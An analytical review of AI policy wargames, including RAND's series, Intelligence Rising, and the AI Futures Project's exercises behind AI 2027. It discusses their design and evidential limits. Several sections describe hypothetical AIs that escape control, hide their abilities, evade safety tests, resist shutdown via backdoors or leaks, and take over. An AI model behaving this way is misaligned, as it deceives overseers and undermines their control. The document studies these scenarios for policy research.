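Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, and 15 of those analysts were junior. The other 17 places went to people with government experience, including former deputy secretaries and current officials from the intelligence agencies and departments such as War, State, Treasury and Commerce. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. The third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

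The mixture of officials and junior analysts lends weight to points that all four groups raised, because both kinds of participant arrived at them separately. It also makes points that only some groups raised harder to interpret. For example, Smith and colleagues report that two groups discussed the public's reaction, but not which two. If those groups had the most officials, the discussion might reflect what people learn in office, but if they had the most analysts, the real committee might neglect the public altogether. Future reports could settle such questions by adding the run number to each finding.

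### Two Moonshots

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on their beliefs about first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of reaching AGI first. Players who thought the advantage would be large favoured an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also readier to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's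 threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The players also disagreed about how much time there was to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. If AGI means a system that can do an office worker's job, a government may have years to adjust. If it means a system that can quickly design a better version of itself, the government might have to make a decision within a week of the system being announced. RAND wants its AGI centre to move beyond disagreements over definitions and consider practical implications. But in Two Moonshots the definition had practical implications, so a facilitator who cut the argument short would have hidden one source of the players' disagreement.

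To speed up American companies, players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving AI developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The case for helping the company depends on its claim being true, but the players recognised that they had no good way to check the claim, or to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic.

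They asked for a government capability to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead. This would be useful but may not be possible to build. Evaluators can test what a model does today, but whether its owner will still be ahead in three years depends on how fast rivals can copy it, whether spies steal it, and how much it speeds up further research. Experts could study these questions for months and still disagree, so a president would probably have to decide without an answer. An exercise could rehearse that decision by giving the players two competent assessments that contradict each other.

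It is also unclear whether beliefs about first-mover advantage drove the advice. Someone who already favours confronting China has a reason to believe in the advantage, and when people state their beliefs and advice together, an observer cannot tell which came first. RAND could test this by telling some groups that a lead in AGI would last for decades and others that it would vanish within months, then comparing their recommendations.

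### Viral Uplift

Ten groups totaling 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts played Viral Uplift. In the scenario, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' main policy disagreement was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The answer depended partly on whether AI merely adds to the biological threat or changes its nature. Watching dangerous people could achieve a good deal if AI mostly helps those who are already dangerous, but limits on the models look more attractive if AI makes many more people dangerous than intelligence agencies can watch. Players also weighed such limits against scientific and commercial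 progress, and discussed what would count as a threshold for deterrence or escalation.

The players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Early warning is a sensible first choice because it would also help against a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if the players were wrong about AI. For the same reason, their choice is weak evidence about AI. Public-health experts have wanted better surveillance for decades, and a group facing an ordinary pandemic might well have put it first. The debate over restricting models is more specific to AI, but the players identified that choice without settling it.

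### The European exercises

RAND Europe has used the same method with governments that have less control over the leading AI companies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each exercise had 15 to 20 players in the role of cabinet members, and the groups included many more serving officials than most of the Robot Insurgency runs.

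In the crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed the model's developer and given it money. To act against the developer, ministers must admit that they misjudged a company they have treated as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Any influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer does not help them with the new model.

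This second turn is cleverer than simply worsening the crisis, because it removes the tool the players just relied on. A plan to make the developer tighten its safeguards may be good in the first turn but useless in the second. Governments whose AI policy relies on a few cooperative companies could test their own plans the same way.

The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. The Cold War game gives reason to doubt this would settle the debate, because the allies in it had fixed three stages of response beforehand and the players argued instead about which stage they had reached. Thresholds would work better if they used facts that officials can establish quickly, such as the number of hospitals offline, rather than words like "severe". Even then, the attacks might cause a kind of damage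 that nobody had thought to measure.

The players also lacked a trustworthy way to judge FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased. They wanted independent technical expertise and thought governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. Shamir and colleagues found that players preferred giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing broad public warnings or staying silent.

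American players had run into much the same problem. In Robot Insurgency they needed to find out what an unfamiliar AI was doing and who owned it, and in Two Moonshots they could not verify a company's claim to have built AGI. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, lists credible technical verification first among the common themes of the Two Moonshots runs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers left the government short of technical information in all three scenarios. But a ministry can easily check for the problem without a game by asking its own staff to evaluate a new model this month without the developer's help.

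### The economic scenarios

In November 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, a synthesis of 26 games that used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". RAND ran the games between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. According to RAND's summary, the disruption could also outpace every tool the government now has.

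Agreement across the 26 games is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the games start from the premise that AI has caused profound economic disruption. Players who say this disruption could overwhelm unemployment insurance are partly repeating what they were told. The games are better suited to finding out which part of the safety net would fail first, or who would have the authority to pay people whose whole occupation had disappeared. Robert Levine's old warning about crisis games also applies here. A busy reader may take the line about outpacing every tool as a forecast, when it is closer to an account of what the players feared.

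RAND also uses the exercises in other studies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five of them with a literature review and interviews to identify what companies and civil society could do about AI risks. It suggests that a small firm that uses AI could make one executive responsible for it, list every use, and make sure that a person can override the system where the consequences are serious. It also suggests that insurers, investors and large customers could reward safer developers, and that unions, employers and charities could prepare for job losses.

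Cibralic and colleagues draw on the literature, interviews and games together for their finding that such groups are well placed to help. Combining the three strengthens the finding if they are independent, but a reader cannot tell what the games added. The interviews or the literature alone might have suggested an inventory of AI uses. If an executive discovered during a game that her company had no such inventory, that would be worth reporting, because it would show that the game uncovered a problem the literature had only predicted.

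### The scale of the series and RAND's own caveats

By October 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours according to Girven, or about 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. By mid-2026, RAND put the number of simulations in the hundreds. The intended audience included policymakers, academics, industry leaders and international partners. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift and the synthesis of the economic games together cover 46 runs. Even allowing for other reports in the series, most runs probably have no detailed public account. This matters more for research than for preparing the players, because outsiders cannot tell whether the unreported runs went the same way.

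Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", but also calls the runs a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. The exercises have to meet a higher standard to serve that second purpose. Player hours measure the effort put into the series, but not whether the groups understood the scenario.

Smith and colleagues call their report on the four Robot Insurgency runs an initial view and say that its list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They also report making small changes to the scenario and the response options between runs to sharpen the discussion. *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that RAND did the same in the 1990s, when it ran its cyberwar exercise six times and revised it along the way. Revising a scenario is sensible when the aim is to discover good questions, but it makes the runs harder to compare. A difference between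 the first group and the fourth could come from the revisions as easily as from the new players.

The team also puts off judging which policies are best until after a "sufficiently large number of runs" of a single scenario, without saying how many that would be. The synthesis of the economic games includes recommendations, but these are steps that participants believed necessary. This restraint is right, though more runs of the same kind will not be enough to justify such judgements. If a hundred groups asked for off-switches in robots, RAND would know that the idea was popular, but not what the switches would cost or how often a hacker would use them to turn off a city's ambulances. In two runs where players worked backwards to prevention, they too worried about this sort of security risk, as well as about civil rights.

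RAND's most promising plan is to give future players some of what earlier players asked for. In a new version of Robot Insurgency, players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or might start with better-protected infrastructure. RAND may also give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. These changes would test whether what players asked for actually helps. For example, if players know from the start that an AI is responsible and still cannot agree on whether to call Beijing, then slow attribution was not their main obstacle.

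## Intelligence Rising, a role-play game of the race to advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI, the teams' choices change what they have to deal with next. A team playing China can steal a company's research, and a team playing the American government can lose an election. In RAND's exercises, players face the same second turn whatever they recommend in the first. Intelligence Rising therefore lets researchers watch decisions interact, but somebody has to rule on what each decision leads to. In each of the 43 games that the main study covers, one of the game's designers did this.

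### From free-form role-play to a structured game

The game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out a role-play about AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The session "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game. Avin kept developing the idea with two other researchers, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

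For two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, such as presidents, generals and campaigners, and could attempt anything. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, the world had 17.1 per cent unemployment, a universal basic income, an AGI whose safety was disputed, and plans for a Chinese city on Mars.

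These games produced plenty of ideas, but they differed so much that the team struggled to find patterns across them. In late summer 2019, the designers and several colleagues spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a structured tabletop game. They held a second design session in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April, during the pandemic. In-person games resumed in 2022, though players still used the online materials on their laptops and phones. The facilitators found that players were more attentive and inventive in the same room. Online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails or something", Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

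A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay, registered in November 2022, now manages the game. Its official purpose is to educate the public, and decision-makers in particular, about transformative technologies. It had an income of about £306,000 in the year to April 2025, according to Open Charities.

### The rules

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the slides that introduce the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers ask players to act as their government or company might, so in Schelling's terms a team's move is a forecast rather than advice.

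A full game lasts four or five hours and often covers 10 to 14 years, with each turn representing two years. A turn starts with negotiation, when teams can bargain, threaten and lie. Each team then chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. A policy action can be anything from a new tax to a naval blockade. A government that uses one action on winning an election and the other on Taiwan has none left that turn for AI safety. Teams can keep their actions or their research secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, announces the public results and tells each team privately how its secret moves went.

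Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. AGI is one form of it. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it assigned to a project.

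The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and three kinds of power. Soft power is influence, hard power is military strength, and cyber power is the ability to hack others and resist being hacked. The scores help the facilitator judge whether an action succeeds, and the results of actions change the scores. Some AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce a global stability score that starts at 7 out of 10. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator settles it with dice after considering factors such as the economy and civil unrest.

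A team that deploys radically transformative AI must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. The technology tree includes safety research, and a team that has neglected it faces a higher risk that its AI is unsafe. Each team has its own victory conditions, but some outcomes make every team lose, so one company's unsafe system can cause a government to lose even if that government made no mistakes.

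### A worked example

Suppose the teams have reached the fourth turn, with global stability at 5. The moves below are invented, but most resemble ones the facilitators have seen.

| Team | First action | Second action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Offer more visas to AI researchers | Campaign for the president's party | Cyberdefence |
| China | Propose an international safety institute | Hack Alphabet and copy its research (secret) | AI safety |
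| Alphabet | Pledge to finish safety research before advancing | Open a laboratory in Europe | The highest level of the tree (secret) |
| Tencent | Fund university scholarships | Lend China its cyber power (secret) | AI safety |

China and Tencent together have 7 points of cyber power against Alphabet's 4. The facilitator decides that the hack will succeed on a roll of three or more, a two-in-three chance, and rolls a four. China's players learn in private that they now have Alphabet's research and that Alphabet is breaking its pledge, while Alphabet's players learn only that their secret project is going well.

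The public news this turn is of visas, scholarships, a safety institute and a pledge, which suggests that cooperation is going well. But nobody has dealt with the job losses that last turn's products caused, and stability falls to 4. The American president's party then loses the election despite the campaign, so the same players must represent a new president who may want to cancel the visas.

China's players now cannot expose Alphabet without admitting to the hack. They could keep copying the research, quietly warn the new president, or attack before Alphabet finishes. This dilemma arose from moves that three teams chose separately and from the odds the facilitator set, rather than from a script. If the hack had required a five, the same roll would have failed, and China would still believe Alphabet's pledge.

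### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2025 study in the journal *Futures* draws on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024, but its data are mainly what three facilitators remembered. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, the study's fourth author, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms that person had completed. The three facilitators then separately listed what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how their own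 views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped the answers on a virtual whiteboard.

Having the facilitators write separate lists was sensible, because it kept one person's memories from shaping everyone's list. But they had been sharing lessons with each other for years, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. People also remember dramatic events, such as a nuclear strike, better than dull ones, such as trade talks, and 26 of the games had no form to correct for this. The study mostly describes how frequently things happened with phrases like "often" or "in quite a few games", when even a tally of the 17 forms would have been more informative.

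### What kept happening

Theft of secret algorithms or model weights was one of the most common events, and the victims often found out only near the end that they had lost their lead. Surprisingly often, one bloc was ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in cyber power and could steal its work. Successful thefts on the last turn could change the outcome of the race within minutes.

The teams usually divided into national blocs. Players representing China and Tencent spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. American companies also usually sided with their government, but they wanted favours in return and deceived it more often. Late in the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States was more likely to form a partnership in which the company kept control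 over deployment.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. Most of these attacks were digital, but some teams used troops, autonomous weapons or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition over chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its factories, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. The facilitators never saw military conflict improve a game's outcome.

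Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one party usually cheated. Agreements that teams negotiated in a hurry on the last turn did especially badly. Games went best when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check each other's compliance.

In the games, companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research into getting ahead. Some games included a pause before anyone reached the highest level, and this often prevented a catastrophe. But no team with radically transformative AI ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this option in almost every game.

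### How the facilitators changed their minds

Running the games made all three facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war. They concluded that a country about to lose might see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. They came to regard promises of autonomy as critical, because the loser has less reason to attack if the winner credibly guarantees that the loser can keep its own government and values. The facilitators say they do not know how to make such a guarantee credible after one side has won.

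They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Part of their reasoning doesn't depend on the game, since losing a race while keeping one's independence is plainly better than a global catastrophe. They also observed that teams playing China tended to take safety seriously, but this is poor evidence about China because the players were mostly from Europe and the United States. The facilitators themselves doubt that players who were confident in a role portrayed it accurately.

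The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to make players consider the possibility and partly to keep the politics familiar. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts, which counts in favour of the technology tree. The designers did worse at predicting who would lead, because they focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and left small start-ups out of the main story.

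### Which findings could come from the rules

For most of the patterns they describe, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the related game mechanics. This is unusually helpful because readers can ask whether players discovered a pattern or the designers built it into the game.

| Pattern | Rule or ruling that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Teams steal research | Teams have cyber power, can act in secret and can develop cyberweapons |
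| The runner-up attacks | Teams have victory conditions, and little time is left |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in private whether it wants to cheat |
| China nationalises companies more easily | An American team must pass extra checks that represent Congress and the courts |
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies' products keep creating concerns, and a government has two actions a turn |
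| Stability declines | Concerns reduce stability unless a team deals with them |

The study's weakest finding is that governments fall behind, which is one of its five main messages for policymakers. The designers say they built the game so that "companies will race ahead and generate concerns" unless governments act early. It is mildly interesting that players seldom did act early, but the game cannot be evidence that real companies outpace real governments, because the designers built that assumption into it.

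A pattern in the game's results can be true even if the rules produced it. For example, an American president would face more legal obstacles to nationalising Alphabet than China's leaders would face with Tencent. But the game only reflects what the facilitator already believed about those obstacles, so a constitutional lawyer would be a better source on how serious they are.

The attacks and broken agreements near the end are harder to interpret. A government that breaks a treaty has to live with the consequences for decades, but the consequences for a player end with the game, so players have little reason to protect their reputation on the last turn. Avin and colleagues' 2020 paper reports that in the first few structured games, before the designers had formalised the victory conditions, various alliances could be stable, including some between governments. This hints that the rules affect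 cooperation, though later players may have been less cooperative for other reasons. The designers could test this by removing the victory conditions from half of their games, or by not telling players which turn will be the last.

The rules did less to produce the national blocs, because nobody told the Chinese teams to sit together. The blocs reflect what the players believed about Chinese companies, which may differ from how those companies would behave.

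### The players

Most of the groups already had an interest in AI. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI risk. The others were for existing groups:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-profits | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
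| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

In 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made play more realistic, which is probably true for the technical choices. But governments decide whether to blockade Taiwan or sign a treaty, and the list of players has no category for governments. Brammer, Vora and colleagues report in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people have played, including some officials. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to run the game for people in Washington, especially in the Trump administration.

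The players' background weakens some findings more than others. People who already fear an AI race may expect it to end in war and play accordingly. They should also be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, yet no team did so. This is the study's most striking result because it goes against what the players were likely to believe. However, players have less reason to delay in a game than in real life, because after four hours they want to know how the story ends, and a bad dice roll has no real consequences.

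The findings about American elections are among the least reliable. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements and tended to end badly for the world. But they also found that even American players were bad at switching from one party's president to the other's, so the disruption may reflect how these players imagine Republicans.

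### The designers' reply

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say their roles as designers, facilitators and authors can push the story in particular directions, and they want other teams to build games and compare results. They defend the game mainly as a teaching tool, but add that its open-ended actions also make it useful for exploring possible futures.

The exploration half of this defence is fairly strong, because even if the game's rules made a route to war likely, analysts can study that route by other means if it is plausible. Avin and colleagues' 2020 paper also cites experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in the roles predicted badly, whether or not they were experts, while groups who acted out the roles did much better. These results support role-play as a method, but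 the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also have to invent the technology and the balance of power, and the experiments do not show that they can do that accurately.

The defence does not cover the study's advice to governments. For example, the study suggests that they examine nationalisation early, in case regulation is not enough. That may be wise, since a rushed nationalisation would probably go badly. But the facilitators' view that nationalisation is the most effective way to coordinate comes partly from games in which they decided how well it worked.

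The designers have collected the right kind of evidence on what the game teaches but have published little of it. CSER says that the team surveys participants before and after play. The 2024 preprint of the *Futures* study mentioned a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, who also helped design the online version, and her colleagues. The 2025 article still listed it as forthcoming, and its results do not appear to be public. For now, the only evidence available is the impressions of the facilitators, who believe that large changes in players' beliefs are possible and that players usually start out discussing privacy and bias and end up discussing catastrophe. That shift in discussion would happen in almost any group, because the technology tree introduces more dangerous systems as the game goes on.

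One of CSER's stated aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, so a survey that found only that players were more worried would not show that they had learned anything true. A better test would be asking players to find the weak point in a draft treaty.

### The Paris session

Reporter Billy Perrigo watched a session in Paris for TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers, and Gruetzemacher facilitated. Early on, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

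By the simulated year 2027, human-level AI was within reach, and none of the teams had spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time and that they should try to work together. They kept racing, and one team eventually deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

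The players chose to deploy despite a clear warning, but the game determined what happened next. As TIME points out, the designers' belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". With a different facilitator, the same decision might have led to a failed product launch. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", and he did not present the ending as a forecast.

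### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. The *Futures* study leaves out games that used it, though they could help explain its finding that players on government teams often struggled to think of effective regulations. If players did much better with the policy tree, the earlier failures may have come from not knowing the options, a problem that real governments with expert staff might not share. If players still reacted too late, the cause would seem to be the race itself or the rules that represent it.

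The charity has since worked with Google DeepMind on *Science 2030*, a role-play about how AI could change science and society. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) lists the two as presenting it in June 2026 with the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. DeepMind's staff know a great deal about what AI can do in a laboratory, but they also work for a company that the game's imaginary policymakers might want to regulate. It would therefore be worth having someone else write the rules for how attempts at regulation turn out.

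## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises and the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, used games to help write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast of how superhuman AI could arrive and what governments and companies might do about it. The forecast draws on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and, according to its website, about 25 tabletop exercises. Because it gives dates for its predictions, events can prove it wrong, so it may eventually be possible to check what the games contributed.

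In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. OpenBrain's AIs then speed up their own improvement, and within about a year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every mental task. Employees find signs that the AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and by 2030 the AIs control nearly everything and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and this works.

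### From the games to the forecast

The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the figures for computing power came from research early in the project. To decide what the AIs would want, the team listed several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story, though Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

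The games therefore probably contributed most to the scenario's politics, such as how a government reacts when it learns of a theft. The project has published its research on computing power and AI goals as supplements, but no comparable record of the 25 games appears to be public, so it is hard to be more precise. With such a record, readers could check how many groups kept racing after a warning.

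In one exchange with a reader, the team used the games as evidence. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches its AI, Agent-4, working against it and cuts off the memory that the AI's copies share. The reader asked why Agent-4, which handled the company's cybersecurity, would let this happen. It could have let a competitor steal it, planted a way back into the network, or leaked damaging information about the people who wanted to stop it. One author called this the best objection so far and offered several reasons why Agent-4 might hold back. The author added that none of the moves the reader described had happened in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

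The author was right to add that qualification. A move that a player thinks of is possible, but a superhuman AI might well think of moves that no player did. Games are therefore better at adding possibilities to a forecast than at ruling them out. In another of the project's exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs do build successors and succeed in passing on their own goals. The exercise raised a good question about that step, and researchers can study it without running another game.

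### How a session runs

A session of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players, according to the project's *About Us* page. The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI 2027* drew on "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants, according to the same page. A dozen games with 14 players each would have involved only 168 people, so about 25 games is a more plausible figure.

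Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it regards this as the last point where its story is close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then but will consider extreme measures afterwards.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon session in which Steven Adler was one of about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Players in other sessions have represented China, Europe and the AI companies. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project guided the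 session, and the players pursued their characters' goals.

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Leaving the AI's values to chance is a good design, because its player doesn't have to decide whether AI is dangerous, and the others must act without knowing whether it is. In a story that circulates among players, the Western side's AI was trustworthy but hid its abilities so that the transition would be smoother. The other Western players were horrified because they assumed it was plotting against them.

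But someone has to set the odds that the AI is misaligned. If four faces of a six-sided die stand for misaligned goals, the AI will be misaligned in about two-thirds of the games, and the number of takeovers will partly reflect that choice. A count of endings would mean little unless the odds were reported with it.

Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. This could make the games too optimistic, but the facilitator's rulings could make them too pessimistic. One participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. Another wished the facilitator had more time to judge inventive strategies. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the games are a poor guide to how likely an AI is to take over.

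Most runs end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. Neither result is surprising, because the game opens with a superhuman programmer and a theft by China. The project also reports that Taiwan "sometimes" gets invaded and that a few games have escalated to a third world war. These outcomes are more interesting because they are not part of the opening, though their frequency may depend on the facilitator. No run can confirm the timetable in *AI 2027*, because the facilitator supplies it.

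Other organisers can keep the exercise's procedure and change its premises. Sentient Futures, a group interested in how AI will affect animals, ran the exercise once unchanged and then wrote its own starting scenario about animal welfare. Its version took three hours and four rounds, with roles for meat companies and animal advocates. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is wrong about the pace of AI could likewise write a scenario with a different pace and see which results still occur.

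### A cautious America and a cautious China

The project sometimes changes the character of one government, and a participant has described two such runs. In the first, similar to what the project calls "Plan A", the American government was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried government, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. The other human players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

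The participant attributed this to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States can expect to win the race, at some risk that AI takes over, while China can expect to lose. China therefore gains from almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. A cautious China has much less to offer an American government that is ahead and does not fear AI. In the game, China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

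This is a good argument, and anyone can check it without playing. It depends on the United States having far more computing power, so it would weaken if China caught up. One run of each variant suggested the argument but cannot show that a cautious China would usually fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and wanted to see it try again. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. The AI's player had drawn goals that made the AI seek power within some ethical limits. China's weak position, its timid play, the late start or the AI's goals could each explain the result. To separate these explanations, the organisers could replay Optimal China several times with the same AI goals, starting half of the games a year earlier.

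The easy win in Plan A is less informative because the organisers had made the leading power willing and able to pause. The game could test only whether the other players would go along with a pause.

Some details of the Optimal China run are useful whatever caused the ending. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. A real company can check whether its own tests have the same gap. Missiles also destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, an attack that destroys 70 units raises a month of Taiwan's output from 3 per cent of the world's stock to 10 per cent. A plan to stop an AI by bombing data centres would therefore also need to account for Taiwan's chip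 factories.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing an AI policy to test it by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they cannot, the proposal is probably flawed. Writing such a scenario is a minimum requirement that makes a proposal worth considering but does not show that it should be adopted.

A story forces its author to decide what happens next, which can reveal several kinds of weakness:

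| Proposal | Question the author must answer | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many countries | Who does what? | The proposal may only express good values |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AGI | Can AI do the new jobs too? | Earlier technologies could not |
| Beat China to AGI | What does the winner do with its lead? | Nobody has decided |
| Sign an international safety agreement | Why would each country keep to it? | Countries may gain by breaking it |
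| Make AI developers liable for harm | Would this stop a company that fears losing to China? | The proposal may miss the main danger |

Writing a scenario led the AI Futures Project to change one of its own plans. In the story, the United States and China agree to pause AI, but after writing it the team realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. The team revised the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and gave that work a higher priority in its policy advice.

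Games can help with the fourth row of the table. The project asks whether a scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody in it has an obvious way to do better by acting differently. It regards its exercises as a source of such scenarios because each player pursues the goals of one role. A reader of the post replied that real leaders often act on ego or whim, as with American tariffs. A player who calmly pursues the national interest may be a poor model of a president. But a treaty that fails even when everyone acts sensibly is flawed, so games can still find faults that a single author has missed.

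### Can authors write the story they want?

Scenario writers can make a policy they favour succeed by writing the story that way. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a large test case for this problem because the team applied scenario scrutiny to its own favourite plan, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends that the plan be adopted and predicts only what would follow if it were.

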